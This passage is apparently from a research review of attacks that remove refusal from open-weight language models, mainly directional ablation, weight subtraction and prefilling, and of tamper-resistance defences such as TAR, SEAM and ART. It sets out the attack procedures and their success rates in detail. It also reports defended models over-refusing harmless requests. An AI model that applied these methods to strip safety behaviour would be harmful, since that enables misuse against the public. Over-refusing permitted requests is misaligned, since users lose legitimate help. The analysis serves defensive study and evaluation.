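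The researchers then computed directions from the three resistant subjects alone and removed up to 12 directions at once. Refusal on these subjects fell from 98.6% to between 20% and 47%, but no edit eliminated it. They call this the one positive result a defender can build on. It may not hold against other kinds of edit, because every edit they tried was direction-based, and Gemma 4 also looked robust until Young used a different method.

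### Can an attacker remove refusal on one subject only?

In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) deliberately tried to produce the kind of uneven results that occurred by accident on GLM-5.3-Flash. They work for a security company and wanted a model that would help with authorised hacking while still refusing other dangerous requests. To find a direction specific to cybersecurity, they compared requests for attacks with educational or defensive questions about the same techniques.

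The clearest success was Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. On Hadetskyi and colleagues' own test prompts, its refusal of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%. The edited model still refused all requests for explicit content, 88% of those for misinformation and 75% of those about violence, but only 44% of those that violated privacy. The effect was weaker on prompts from public test sets, where refusal of cybercrime requests fell from 88% to 51%. Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that their edited models complied best with requests similar to the ones used to compute the direction.

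This result complicates the earlier finding, from a two-billion-parameter Qwen model, that directional ablation fails when the harmful and harmless prompts cover the same topics. Topic-matched prompts can evidently produce a working direction in a much larger model, at least for the matched topic.

Hadetskyi and colleagues applied one fixed procedure to 24 open-weight models with between 0.6 billion and a trillion parameters. Editing 30% of the layers reduced refusal of cybercrime requests by an average of 15.5 points and refusal of misinformation requests by 22.3 points, although the prompts used to find the direction were about cybersecurity. Model size was a poor predictor of the drop. Refusal fell by up to 38.9 points in Qwen3 8B, by 1.4 points in Qwen3 14B, and not at all in Mistral Large, which has 123 billion parameters.

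They conclude that the safety-training method and the architecture are the best predictors of how a model responds. The sample can hardly support this for training methods, because nearly every method in it belongs to a single developer, whose other practices could explain the result equally well. Calling a model "resistant" is also risky. Mistral Large resisted a fixed procedure with a narrow set of prompts, but they note that other direction-based methods do remove its refusals, across all subjects rather than one.

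### What happens to other abilities

Most edits have little effect on standard test scores. In the study of 24 models, MMLU scores changed by 0.6 points or less in 23 models and fell by 2.8 points in the other. GLM-5.3-Flash showed no detectable change on four tests, though its MMLU sample was too small to rule out a loss of up to 3.7 points. In Young's main comparison of 42 models, each model's average score on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and programming changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points.

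The exceptions are large, however. In December 2025, Young compared four public editing tools on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Changes in scores on the GSM8K mathematics problems ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, both on the same model, Yi 1.5 9B, edited with different tools. The gain is about the size of the measurement error, but the loss is far larger.

Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share some machinery. But another edit left the same model's mathematical ability intact, so the details of the edit probably matter more. The study reports refusal rates for only one of the tools, so it can't show which edit best balances removing refusal against damaging the model. A tool that did less damage may have removed less refusal. Young also ran each edit only once and had scores for the unedited versions of only three models.

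Edits also reduce over-refusal. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly refused 6 of 250 harmless requests before the edit and none afterwards. In Young's 2026 comparison, refusal of harmless requests fell significantly in 41 of 42 edited models, and the exception was the Gemma 4 edit that had not worked at all. This reduction benefits some users and gives people a harmless reason to publish and download edited models.

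### Fewer refusals, more compliance and more competent help

A model that no longer refuses may still change the subject, give general advice or produce nonsense instead of doing what the user asked. In Young's tests of larger edited models, a separate classifier judged only 75.1% of the answers that WildGuard did not count as refusals to be harmful.

Compliance also doesn't make a model good at the task. In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) measured compliance and skill separately in three Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 10 requests for misuse and 30 legitimate security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code. Removing the refusal direction raised compliance with the misuse requests from 0.10 to 0.47, but the average score on the security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

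Removing a random direction gave a security score of 0.47 and left unsafe compliance at 0.10. The effect on compliance was therefore specific to the refusal direction, but most of the small gain in competence could be noise. Training the models on 240 security examples raised the score to 0.87, so they had been limited mostly by a lack of skill, which removing refusals does not provide.

David and Gervais removed the direction from the residual stream while the models ran, rather than editing the weights. The sample was small. With three models and 10 misuse requests each, the rise from 0.10 to 0.47 means a change from 3 answers to 14 out of 30. They measured competence only on legitimate tasks, so they did not directly measure how useful the harmful answers were.

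The models were also small, so the reassuring part of the result may not hold for larger ones. If an edit leaves a model's abilities mostly intact, the quality of its harmful help will depend on how capable the original model was. Even if a small model is nearly useless to an attacker once it stops refusing, a large one may be very useful after the same edit.

Counting refusals can also miss changes in the quality of answers. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four models of 27 to 72 billion parameters with versions that had their refusal direction removed. They gave the models harmless but sensitive-sounding requests in six languages and had a language model judge which answer was more helpful. On the hardest of three test sets, refusals accounted for most of the difference in helpfulness between languages. On the other two, refusals accounted for little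 of it, and the judge's preferences depended mainly on how practical and complete the answers were. Measuring how much an edit helps an attacker therefore requires reading or grading the answers as well as counting refusals.

### How measurement misleads

Keyword counts take little compute, so most editing tools use them to guide their searches. These counts can miss real refusals and also report false ones. For example, an edited model may answer a harmful request in full but add a warning that the activity is illegal, which a keyword search counts as a refusal. In Young's 2025 comparison, keyword matching gave a success rate of 72.2% on 900 answers, while a trained classifier counted 95.7% as non-refusals. The difference was mostly due to such warnings.

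The opposite error occurs when a model refuses without using any of the listed phrases. Asked about self-harm, for example, it might express concern and suggest a helpline. On SimpleSafetyTests, one of the sets used with GLM-5.3-Flash, the edited model's refusal rate was 34% according to a check for standard opening phrases and 48% according to a language-model judge.

Keyword counts also depend on how much of each answer the search reads. In Young's 2026 study, keywords and WildGuard agreed on average only over the first 100 tokens. Over full answers, keywords counted 8.4 points more refusals, because warnings tend to come late. Keywords were also less reliable on edited models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the agreement between keywords and WildGuard was 0.73 for the original models and 0.39 for the edited ones. Two trained judges agreed at 0.82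 on the edited models, but they could share the same mistakes, since nobody checked their verdicts against human labels.

Search tools also need a quick check that an edit has not damaged the model. Many use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's probabilities for the first token, P, and the edited model's, Q:

D = Σ P log(P / Q)

Suppose the original model starts an answer with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Here" 40% of the time, and the edited model starts with each half the time. Then D is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02 with natural logarithms. Young's limit was 0.1, so the edited model would pass easily, regardless of what it wrote after the first word.

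The check was almost no help in predicting lost ability. Across 56 edited models, the correlation between first-token divergence and the change in test scores was −0.03. Gemma 4 with the corrected edit met the limit but still lost 53 points on a programming test. A measure that covered every token of the original model's answers had a stronger correlation with the change in scores, at −0.48.

The best score among many edits overstates how well a typical edit works, especially when the test set is small. The 12 edits aimed at GLM-5.3-Flash's resistant subjects were tested on only 73 prompts. If all 12 had the same true refusal rate of 30% and their errors were independent, chance alone would bring the lowest measured rate down to about 21%. The lowest rate according to the judge was 20%, with eight directions removed, but keyword matching gave the best score to the edit that removed three.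 *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* rightly does not name a best edit.

Some of the edits that removed more directions also caused more answers to reach the length limit before they were finished, up to 20.5% of answers. If the judge doesn't count an unfinished answer as a refusal, the refusal rate can fall without the model becoming more helpful to an attacker.

An attacker can make many attempts and keep the best, so the best result is still worth knowing. Measuring it fairly means choosing the edit on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another, as Young did. A single failed attempt can also mislead defenders into thinking a model is safe. Young recommends testing with at least two kinds of edit and two random seeds, using prompts from several sources and more than one judge, and having people check a sample of the answers.

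### How common are edited models?

Nine of the ten original models in Young's 2026 comparison already had versions with refusals removed, published by other people. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, and Young then published edited versions of it behind a form that grants access automatically. This count doesn't show how many edited versions exist or how many people use them. Young tested the public versions of only five of the nine models, so some edited versions of the other four may work poorly.

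Very large models can also be edited. Hadetskyi and colleagues report that public edited versions of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 refuse between 0% and 20% of requests across all subjects, and the company that ran the GLM-5.3-Flash study published its edited model under the same licence as the original. Many misusers can therefore download an edited model instead of making one themselves.

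## What do tamper-resistance methods assume about the attacker, and what happens when the assumption fails?

The models in these experiments had ordinary safety training, which their developers did not design to survive changes to the weights. Other researchers have tried to build safeguards that do. Most of their methods are designed to resist fine-tuning, so the researchers describe the attacker by the number of training steps, the number of harmful examples, and the learning rate. Weight arithmetic involves no training. When Kuo and colleagues used directional ablation on models protected by two of the best-known methods, one method gave little protection, and the evidence for the other is mixed.

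### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, for example by training it to refuse. In a second stage, TAR repeatedly fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, checks how unsafe the result is, and adjusts the original weights to make the attacked model safer. It looks for weights θ that minimise

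λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over a set of such attacks. L_TR is high when the attacked model is unsafe. L_retain rises if the model gets worse at harmless text or if its residual stream moves away from its original values. The two λ values set the balance between these losses. If three simulated attacks leave L_TR losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, training aims to lower their average, 0.5. Attacks outside the set don't affect that average.

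Each simulated attack is a series of gradient steps, and tracing how the final loss depends on the starting weights through all of them would take a lot of computation. TAR uses a shortcut that treats the attack's change to the weights as a constant. Suppose a weight is 0.80, the attack moves it to 0.74, and the gradient of L_TR at 0.74 is 2. With a step size of 0.01, TAR subtracts 0.02 from the original 0.80, and the next simulated attack starts from 0.78.

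The choice of L_TR matters. An earlier method tried to raise the attacker's training loss, but Tamirisa and colleagues found that models learned to raise it only for the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. For hazardous knowledge, TAR instead rewards an attacked model for spreading its probabilities evenly over the possible next tokens. For refusal, it rewards the model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

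TAR's developers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 against simulated attacks of 64 steps and tested it against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. On the biosecurity questions in WMDP, where guessing gives 25%, the undefended model scored 70.5%. After the attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while models defended with the four other methods averaged 61% or more.

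The average hides some failures, since six of the 26 attacks brought the TAR model's score above 50%, and the most effective brought it to 68%. An attacker would keep that one. The version of TAR for refusal did less well. After five fine-tuning attacks, its average attack success rate on HarmBench was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the undefended model. (The text of the paper gives TAR's figure as 61.7%.)

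TAR generalises to longer attacks than those it trained on. In one test of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss stayed high throughout. TAR generalises less well to different kinds of attack. An early version had not been trained against attacks that train the model first on harmless text and then on hazardous text, and after two attacks of this type the model scored 58.7% on the biosecurity questions. Adding a 64-step version of the attack to the simulated set lowered the score to 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. The result also gives reason to expect little protection against directional ablation, which is very different from fine-tuning and was not in any version of the set.

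### Making harmful training destroy the model

The second method, SEAM, comes from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*. It lets the attacker's training proceed but tries to make it ruin the model. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. SEAM adds their cosine similarity to the quantity that training minimises:

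L_sd = cos(g_a, g_b)

The cosine similarity between the two gradients is lowest, at −1, when they point in opposite directions. A fine-tuning attack that makes the model better at harmful answers then also makes it worse at ordinary ones. Here g_a is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, and g_b is the gradient of the loss on ordinary answers. The attack changes the weights by Δ = −ηg_a, where η is the step size, and a small change Δ changes the ordinary loss by about g_b · Δ. If g_a is (3, 4), g_b is (−3, −4) and η is 0.01, the harmful loss falls by about 0.25 and the ordinary loss rises by about 0.25.

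The full objective is

L = L_ul + αL_up + βL_sd

where L_ul pushes the model away from harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more steps to bring them back, and L_up teaches it to refuse. The weights α and β balance the three terms.

Because L_sd contains gradients, minimising it would normally require second derivatives, which are impractical to compute for billions of weights. Wang and colleagues estimate them from gradients at two nearby points. For example, if the gradient for a single weight is 2.00 when the weight is 0.500 and 2.03 when it is 0.501, the second derivative is about 0.03 / 0.001 = 30. They also prove a bound on the error of their estimate.

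Tamper-resistance methods assume an attacker who has full access to the weights and can choose the learning rate and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). This attacker has more control than one who fine-tunes through a provider's service, but is still assumed to attack by fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues report that weak attacks on models protected by SEAM, one such method, left them with low harmfulness scores, while strong attacks made the models unusable.

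### Other defences against fine-tuning

RepNoise trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful text look like random noise, which leaves less information for fine-tuning to use. Booster looks for weights from which harmful fine-tuning makes little progress. AntiDote trains a second network to generate harmful low-rank weight updates while training the model to stay safe after those updates are added.

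A closed-form edit, such as checkpoint subtraction or directional ablation, is calculated from a formula without repeated adjustment. The table compares what each tamper-resistance method assumes about the attacker.

| Method | Assumed attack | Budget | Closed-form edit tested by its developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Fine-tuning, with full access to the weights | 500 steps given as an example; most test attacks used 500 | No |
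| SEAM | Fine-tuning of all weights or of small add-on matrices | No fixed limit; learning rate and number of harmful examples vary | Not part of the threat model |
| RepNoise | Harmful fine-tuning | Unclear | Unclear |
| Booster | Harmful fine-tuning | Unclear | Unclear |
| AntiDote | Harmful low-rank updates | Unclear | Unclear |

"Unclear" means that later papers' short accounts of these methods do not show whether the developers set a budget or ran such a test. Kuo and colleagues write that nobody had previously tested TAR and SEAM systematically against ablation or prefilling.

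### Why a budget in training steps does not cover an edit

A typical claim of tamper resistance has this form:

safety(θ_T) ≥ s for every T ≤ 500

where θ_T is the set of weights that an attacker reaches after T steps of fine-tuning. The claim concerns only weights that lie on a fine-tuning path. A defence can satisfy it by making those paths lead nowhere, for example by making the gradient very small.

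Suppose refusal depends on one weight, which is 0.80 in the defended model, and fails when the weight drops below 0.60. If the defence makes the gradient so small that each training step moves the weight by only 0.0001, 500 steps can lower it only to 0.75, and breaking refusal would take about 2,000. The developer can truthfully report that the model withstands 500 steps, but an attacker who subtracts 0.30 from the weight gets 0.50 immediately. Subtraction doesn't use the gradient, so making the model withstand more training steps wouldn't prevent this attack.

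The TAR paper explicitly considers only attackers who fine-tune the model with reasonable limits on computing power, and it excludes jailbreaks through prompts. The number of steps therefore measures only the effort needed to attack by fine-tuning, though a reader who sees the number alone might take it for the effort needed by any method.

SEAM's trap does not depend entirely on how the attacker changes the weights. If the gradients of the harmful and ordinary losses were exactly opposite, any small change that lowered the harmful loss would raise the ordinary loss by a proportional amount, whether the attacker used a gradient step or a formula. This need not stop ablation, for two reasons.

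First, training lowers the cosine similarity but need not bring it to −1. Suppose the gradient of the harmful loss, g_a, is (1, 0) and the gradient of the ordinary loss, g_b, is (−0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is −0.6. A small fine-tuning step in the direction (−1, 0) raises the ordinary loss by 0.6 for each unit it lowers the harmful loss. But a small step in the direction (−1, −1) lowers the ordinary loss by 0.2 for each unit it lowers the harmful loss. A model with billions of weights has many directions that lower both losses. Second, gradients describe only the effects of small changes, and projecting a whole direction out of a matrix may be a large one. The gradients at the starting point are of little use for predicting the effect of a change that large.

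### What each attack costs to compute

These attacks require very different amounts of computing. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights, prompts are 100 tokens long, and processing one token takes two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Training then takes about six operations per weight for each token, because the backward pass takes roughly twice as much computing as the forward pass.

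Checkpoint subtraction takes three operations per weight: subtracting the base model from the aligned one, multiplying by the strength λ, and subtracting the result. The total is 24 billion operations, about as many as the model uses to process one and a half tokens. The attacker spends most of the time reading and writing files, since each checkpoint takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

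For directional ablation, running 256 prompts (25,600 tokens) through the model takes about 410 trillion operations. The projection adds at most four operations per weight, which is negligible.

In one example of a thorough fine-tuning attack, from the *TamperTest* benchmark, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) fine-tuned models for 500 steps on eight texts at a time, each up to 2,048 tokens long. That is about 8.2 million tokens if every text is full length. A small attack might use 100 harmful examples of 300 tokens each and go through them five times, for a total of 150,000 tokens.

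Searching for good settings can take far more computation than the edit. Suppose an attacker tries 96 versions of an ablation on 100 test prompts, and each answer is 128 tokens long. The model then processes about 2.2 million tokens, and a judge model with 13 billion parameters must process them all too.

| Operation | Tokens | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint subtraction | None | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ |
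| Ablation with settings already known | 25,600 | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Small fine-tuning attack | 150,000 | 7.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Search over 96 ablations, with judge | 2.2 million | 9.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 500-step fine-tuning attack | 8.2 million | 3.9 × 10¹⁷ |

Under these assumptions, the 500-step attack takes about 1,000 times as much compute as a single ablation and about 16 million times as much as subtraction. Searching for ablation settings takes over 200 times as much compute as the ablation itself and about 13 times as much as the small fine-tuning attack. So ablation doesn't always take less compute than fine-tuning if the attacker has to find the settings. But fine-tuning needs a search too, and Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each combination of model and attack.

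None of these amounts of compute would deter a determined attacker. A data-centre GPU that sustains 200 trillion operations per second would need about 2 seconds for the ablation, 8 minutes for the search and 33 minutes for the 500-step attack. In practice, generating answers takes longer than the operation count implies, and fine-tuning every weight takes more memory than many single GPUs have.

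### Ablating TAR and SEAM

Kuo and colleagues trained models with TAR and SEAM themselves, using the same public dataset for both. They computed a refusal direction at each layer from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. For each edit, they projected one layer's direction out of the two matrices in that layer that write to the residual stream, at one of three strengths. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so this gave 96 possible edits. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any one of these edits made the model comply.

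These are the attack success rates before and after ablation, from the main results:

| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM made the model refuse more before the attack, but afterwards the model's compliance rate was only 1 to 12 points lower than the undefended model's. TAR did much better. Its weakest result after ablation, 62% compliance on AdvBench, was still 35 points below the undefended model's. But before any attack, the TAR model complied with 29% of HarmBench requests, four times as many as the undefended model.

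Kuo and colleagues also tried prefilling every response with the same opening. On its own, this raised attack success by at most 9 percentage points in these eight-billion-parameter models, but it worked better on some smaller ones. On BeaverTails, attack success against a Qwen model with SEAM rose from 1% to 16% with ablation alone, 34% with prefilling alone, and 63% with both. Against a three-billion-parameter Llama with SEAM, success was 41% with ablation alone and 80% with both. An evaluator who tries the two attacks only separately could therefore badly underestimate how exposed a model is.

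*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, a workshop paper, reports nearly the same range of results for the same two attacks on the same three test sets. It appears to be an earlier version of the same study, so it is not independent confirmation.

### How much depends on having 96 attempts

A score that counts the best of 96 attempts can be high even if no single edit works well. Suppose each edit broke a different random 4% of requests. The chance that a given request survived all 96 would be 0.96⁹⁶, or about 2%, so the attack would score 98%. Kuo and colleagues therefore also tested smaller budgets, with edits chosen either at random or by their success on separate validation prompts:

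| Test set and defence | One random edit | One chosen edit | Ten chosen edits | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, SEAM | 4% | 58% | 70% | 73% |
| BeaverTails, TAR | 5% | 6% | 15% | 26% |
| AdvBench, SEAM | 4% | 84% | 96% | 96% |
| AdvBench, TAR | 13% | 30% | 52% | 68% |
| HarmBench, SEAM | 5% | 8% | 93% | 93% |
| HarmBench, TAR | 30% | 40% | 61% | 77% |

Against SEAM, an attacker needs only a few edited copies. One chosen edit was enough on two of the test sets. On HarmBench, the first chosen edit performed poorly, but five chosen edits reached 90%.

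Much of the attack's success against TAR comes from the number of attempts. On BeaverTails, the unedited TAR model complied with 5% of requests, and the best single edit found in validation raised this only to 6%. The main results show a rise from 5% to 26%, but they compare 96 attempts on the edited models with one attempt on the original. A fairer control would also give the unedited model 96 attempts, by sampling different answers or adding random changes to its weights. The published tables don't include this control, so it is unknown how much of the rise comes from removing the refusal direction.

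The attack was weak in that each edit changed only one layer. In the 320-billion-parameter GLM model, partial edits removed far less refusal than a complete one. A complete projection might break TAR more often than any of these 96 edits did, but Kuo and colleagues do not report one.

### Conflicting figures for TAR

The two tables above give different success rates for TAR after the full search. The main results list 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench, while the table of smaller budgets lists 68% and 77%, although its caption describes the same search. The October 2026 version still has this discrepancy and does not explain it. The figures for SEAM match, as do those for TAR on BeaverTails.

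The difference on AdvBench is small, but the one on HarmBench changes the conclusion. The model already complied with 29% of requests, so ablation would have had almost no effect if the 33% figure is right, but would have made it comply with most of them if the 77% figure is right. The two tables can't both be right, because five random edits reach 52% in the second, and a search over all 96 can't do worse than five of them. The higher figure is at least consistent with the others in its row. The starting rate of 29% is also odd, since according to the paper's summary, success rates rose from below 10%.

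The results may also depend on which model scores the answers. A supplementary comparison that used a different one seems to put ablation's success rate against TAR on BeaverTails at 83% instead of 26%. That table is hard to read, so the figure needs checking, but a gap this large would remove most of TAR's apparent advantage. For the smallest Llama model with SEAM, different tables also give three different results for ablation on BeaverTails (23%, 38% and 43%). The conclusion that TAR partly holds depends on how these discrepancies are resolved, but the conclusion that SEAM fails against ablation at eight billion parameters does not.

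### Why TAR may have held better

Kuo and colleagues suggest that TAR suppresses harmful behaviour more strongly than SEAM because it trains on the results of simulated attacks, while SEAM mostly pushes the model away from harmful answers. They found that after ablation, the internal activations for harmful and harmless prompts were most clearly separated in the TAR model, less so in the SEAM model, and least in the undefended one. The models' resistance to the attack followed the same order. This fits the idea that a model can still refuse harmful prompts if its activations still distinguish them from harmless ones, but three models are too few to establish the cause.

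A related explanation is that TAR trains the model to prefer refusals at many different settings of its weights, all slightly damaged by fine-tuning. This could give refusal some redundancy, so that it survives other kinds of damage. Nobody has tested this directly. Kuo and colleagues simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, compared with 64 in the original work. Tamirisa and colleagues found that longer simulations improved resistance to fine-tuning. If longer simulations also improved resistance to ablation, the redundancy explanation would be more likely.

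The advantage does not carry over to every model. These are the success rates on BeaverTails after ablation:

| Model | Undefended | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 68% | 38% | 16% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 59% | 41% | 22% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 85% | 73% | 26% |
| Qwen, 1–2 billion | 70% | 16% | 26% |
| Gemma, 1 billion | 93% | 80% | 76% |

TAR protected all three Llama models but gave little protection to Gemma, and on Qwen it did slightly worse than SEAM. A developer can't assume from the Llama results that TAR would protect a different model. ART, which Kuo and colleagues propose, addresses the gap in the assumed attacks more directly by adding ablation to the training.

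Another possible explanation is that TAR damages the model, since a model that writes worse answers to everything will also produce fewer answers that a judge calls harmful. Kuo and colleagues measured how closely each model's answers to ordinary instructions matched reference answers. TAR lowered the score from 31.6 to 28.9 for the largest Llama and from 29.0 to 22.9 for the smallest, while SEAM lowered it by at most 0.8 points. TAR also raised the refusal rate on harmless instructions from 0.1% to 2.4% for the largest and from 0.5% to 5.4% for the smallest. These losses are probably too small to explain the drop from 85% to 26% on their own.

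Other measurements of TAR show much larger losses. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that it lowered scores by an average of 10.6 points in subjects unrelated to the removed knowledge, and that the refusal version's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Hossain and colleagues tested weights that TAR's developers had published, which scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

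Dahlgren and Muhamed came to a similar conclusion using a combined measure of safety and ability. They multiply the share of hazardous biology questions a model gets wrong by its average score on three general tests, and track the product during 500 steps of fine-tuning. A model that gets 60% of the hazardous questions wrong and 50% of the general ones right scores 0.30. TAR came last of 11 models, at 0.145 (0.161 in the paper's text), while an undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316.

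The TAR model got 91.7% of the hazardous questions wrong on average, while guessing among four options would get only 75% wrong. A model that does worse than guessing is probably failing to give a valid answer much of the time, so its high safety score doesn't show that the defence removed only dangerous knowledge. Its average score of 14.4% on the general tests supports this reading.

### What the wider tests cover

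*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 workshop study, supports the main finding on different models. It tested Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model whose developers had built safety into its pretraining, and a one-billion-parameter Llama with a self-destructive safeguard. One attack combined a malicious system prompt with prefilling, and the other removed refusal from the model's internal representations as it ran. Harmful responses increased substantially, and the researchers recommended testing models at the level of prompts, representations and weights before release. Their summary gives no percentages, so the study broadens Kuo and colleagues' results but can't show how well any one safeguard holds.

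*TamperBench*, the largest comparison of tamper resistance, reports on nine threats, none of which is a closed-form edit. Eight are kinds of fine-tuning. Two of these use harmless data, three train directly on harmful data (one changes all the weights, one trains small add-on matrices, and one uses several languages), and three hide the harmful behaviour behind a trigger, a style of writing or a competing instruction. The ninth threat alters the model's internal representation of a prompt while the model runs. Hossain and colleagues write that their software also implements attacks that ablate refusal directions, but none of these is among the nine.

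Within those limits, each of the 21 models, including the five with special defences, had at least one attack that raised its graded harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1 while reducing its general ability by no more than a tenth. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it started from a model that had already lost more than half its score on the general test.

Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences, including TAR and Booster, and applied them to three models with eight billion parameters each. With Booster, the scores of the two aligned models stayed within 0.04 of their undefended scores. TAR lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

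The assumption about budgets can fail even when the attacker does fine-tune. Since some of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, Hossain and colleagues also ran an attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. After they tuned Booster against this weaker attack, it reduced the harmfulness score on Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every version of Booster and TAR they tried scored at least 0.82. Booster evidently does what its designers intended, but an attacker with the weights can train for longer on more harmful data.

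The step counts that developers report are also unreliable. Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, observe that papers on new defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while tests by other researchers found that the best methods resist several hundred. Kuo and colleagues note that earlier studies broke TAR with simple changes to the fine-tuning procedure.

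One of the 21 models had a defence called ReFAT, which simulates the removal of refusal directions during training. *TamperBench* tested it only against fine-tuning and altered prompt representations, so its scores do not show how well it resists the attack it was designed to resist.

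## Do defences designed against refusal-direction removal hold?

ReFAT is one of several defences against directional ablation or the closely related pruning attacks. ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART train the model to refuse even while a simulated attack removes its refusal direction. Extended refusal and ABS-Align spread refusal over more tokens or neurons. AMRA and DDO mislead the attacker about where the refusal direction lies, and INSEP makes harmful and harmless prompts hard to tell apart along that direction. All eight try to keep the model refusing, unlike Russinovich's proposed deceptive defence.

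Most of these defences work well against a single difference-in-means edit on at least some models. Several fail against an attacker who searches through many edits or re-estimates the refusal direction after each one, and some look safe mainly because they have damaged the model.

### Training refusal to survive a simulated ablation

Kuo and colleagues designed ART so that developers could add it to other defences. It works like TAR, except that the simulated attack is a projection instead of a series of fine-tuning steps. At each training step, ART computes a difference in means for every layer from a small batch of examples. It projects each direction out of its own layer, one layer at a time, and keeps the edit that makes harmful answers most likely. With that edit in place, it computes

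L_ar = −log(CE + ε)

where CE is the edited model's loss on harmful answers and ε is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Training lowers L_ar, which raises the loss and makes harmful answers less likely after the attack. Raising the loss from 1 to 2 lowers L_ar by 0.69, but raising it from 4 to 5 lowers it by only 0.22, so training gains little by pushing an already high loss further. ART then applies the gradient to the original, unedited weights, together with a second term that keeps acceptable answers likely.

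On a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, ART cut the success rate of ablation on BeaverTails from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to other defences lowered the rate from 80% to 64% for SEAM and from 76% to 55% for TAR. On the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, ART alone lowered the rate by 34 percentage points but did nothing against fine-tuning. With TAR and ART combined, the model still complied with 67% of requests after ablation and 43% after fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that no defence they tested closed the gap between attacked and unattacked models. ART also made the Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless instructions, up from none.

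ReFAT and DeepRefusal also remove refusal directions during fine-tuning, but with a set probability instead of by looking for the most damaging layer. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) tested published ReFAT weights for Llama 3 8B. Ablation succeeded on 4.4% of harmful requests, compared with 85.1% for the undefended model. But the ReFAT model answered only 60.4% of 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as questions about killing a computer process, while the undefended model answered 94.8%. When Muhamed and colleagues trained other models with ReFAT, ablation never succeeded on Yi 1.5 but succeeded 57.6% of the time on Mistral 7B.

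DeepRefusal has a similar problem with harmless prompts. *Addition by Subtraction* reports that on Llama 3 8B, DeepRefusal lowered the graded harmfulness score after ablation from 0.75 to 0.07, but the defended model refused 48 of 100 harmless prompts, up from 5. This happened even though DeepRefusal's training data includes examples meant to prevent it.

### Spreading refusal over more tokens and neurons

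Extended refusal fine-tunes a model so that the signal to refuse appears at many token positions instead of a few. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a survey of how developers tested earlier defences. The tests it lists for extended refusal are too limited to judge the defence by, because they covered three models with up to 7 billion parameters and one kind of ablation, and did not compare it with any other defence.

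There is more evidence on ABS-Align, the method in *Addition by Subtraction* that disables safety-related neurons during training. It starts by running the TwinBreak pruning attack on the developer's own model. For each neuron, TwinBreak averages the absolute difference in activation between matched harmful and harmless prompts. If a neuron's activations are 0.2 and 1.0 on one pair of prompts and 0.5 and 0.1 on another, its score is (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6. TwinBreak prunes the 1% of neurons with the highest scores in each of five rounds.

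ABS-Align then restores the model, freezes the safety neurons it found, and switches off only the highest-scoring ones. It trains the rest of the network to prefer refusals over harmful answers, periodically switching off the next batch of safety neurons. By the end of training, all of them are off and the model has to refuse without them. ABS-Align then switches them back on, so the released model has both the original safety neurons and the refusal mechanisms it learned without them.

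*Addition by Subtraction* reports these graded scores, from 0 to 1, before and after the defence:

| Model | TwinBreak | NeuroStrike | Directional ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
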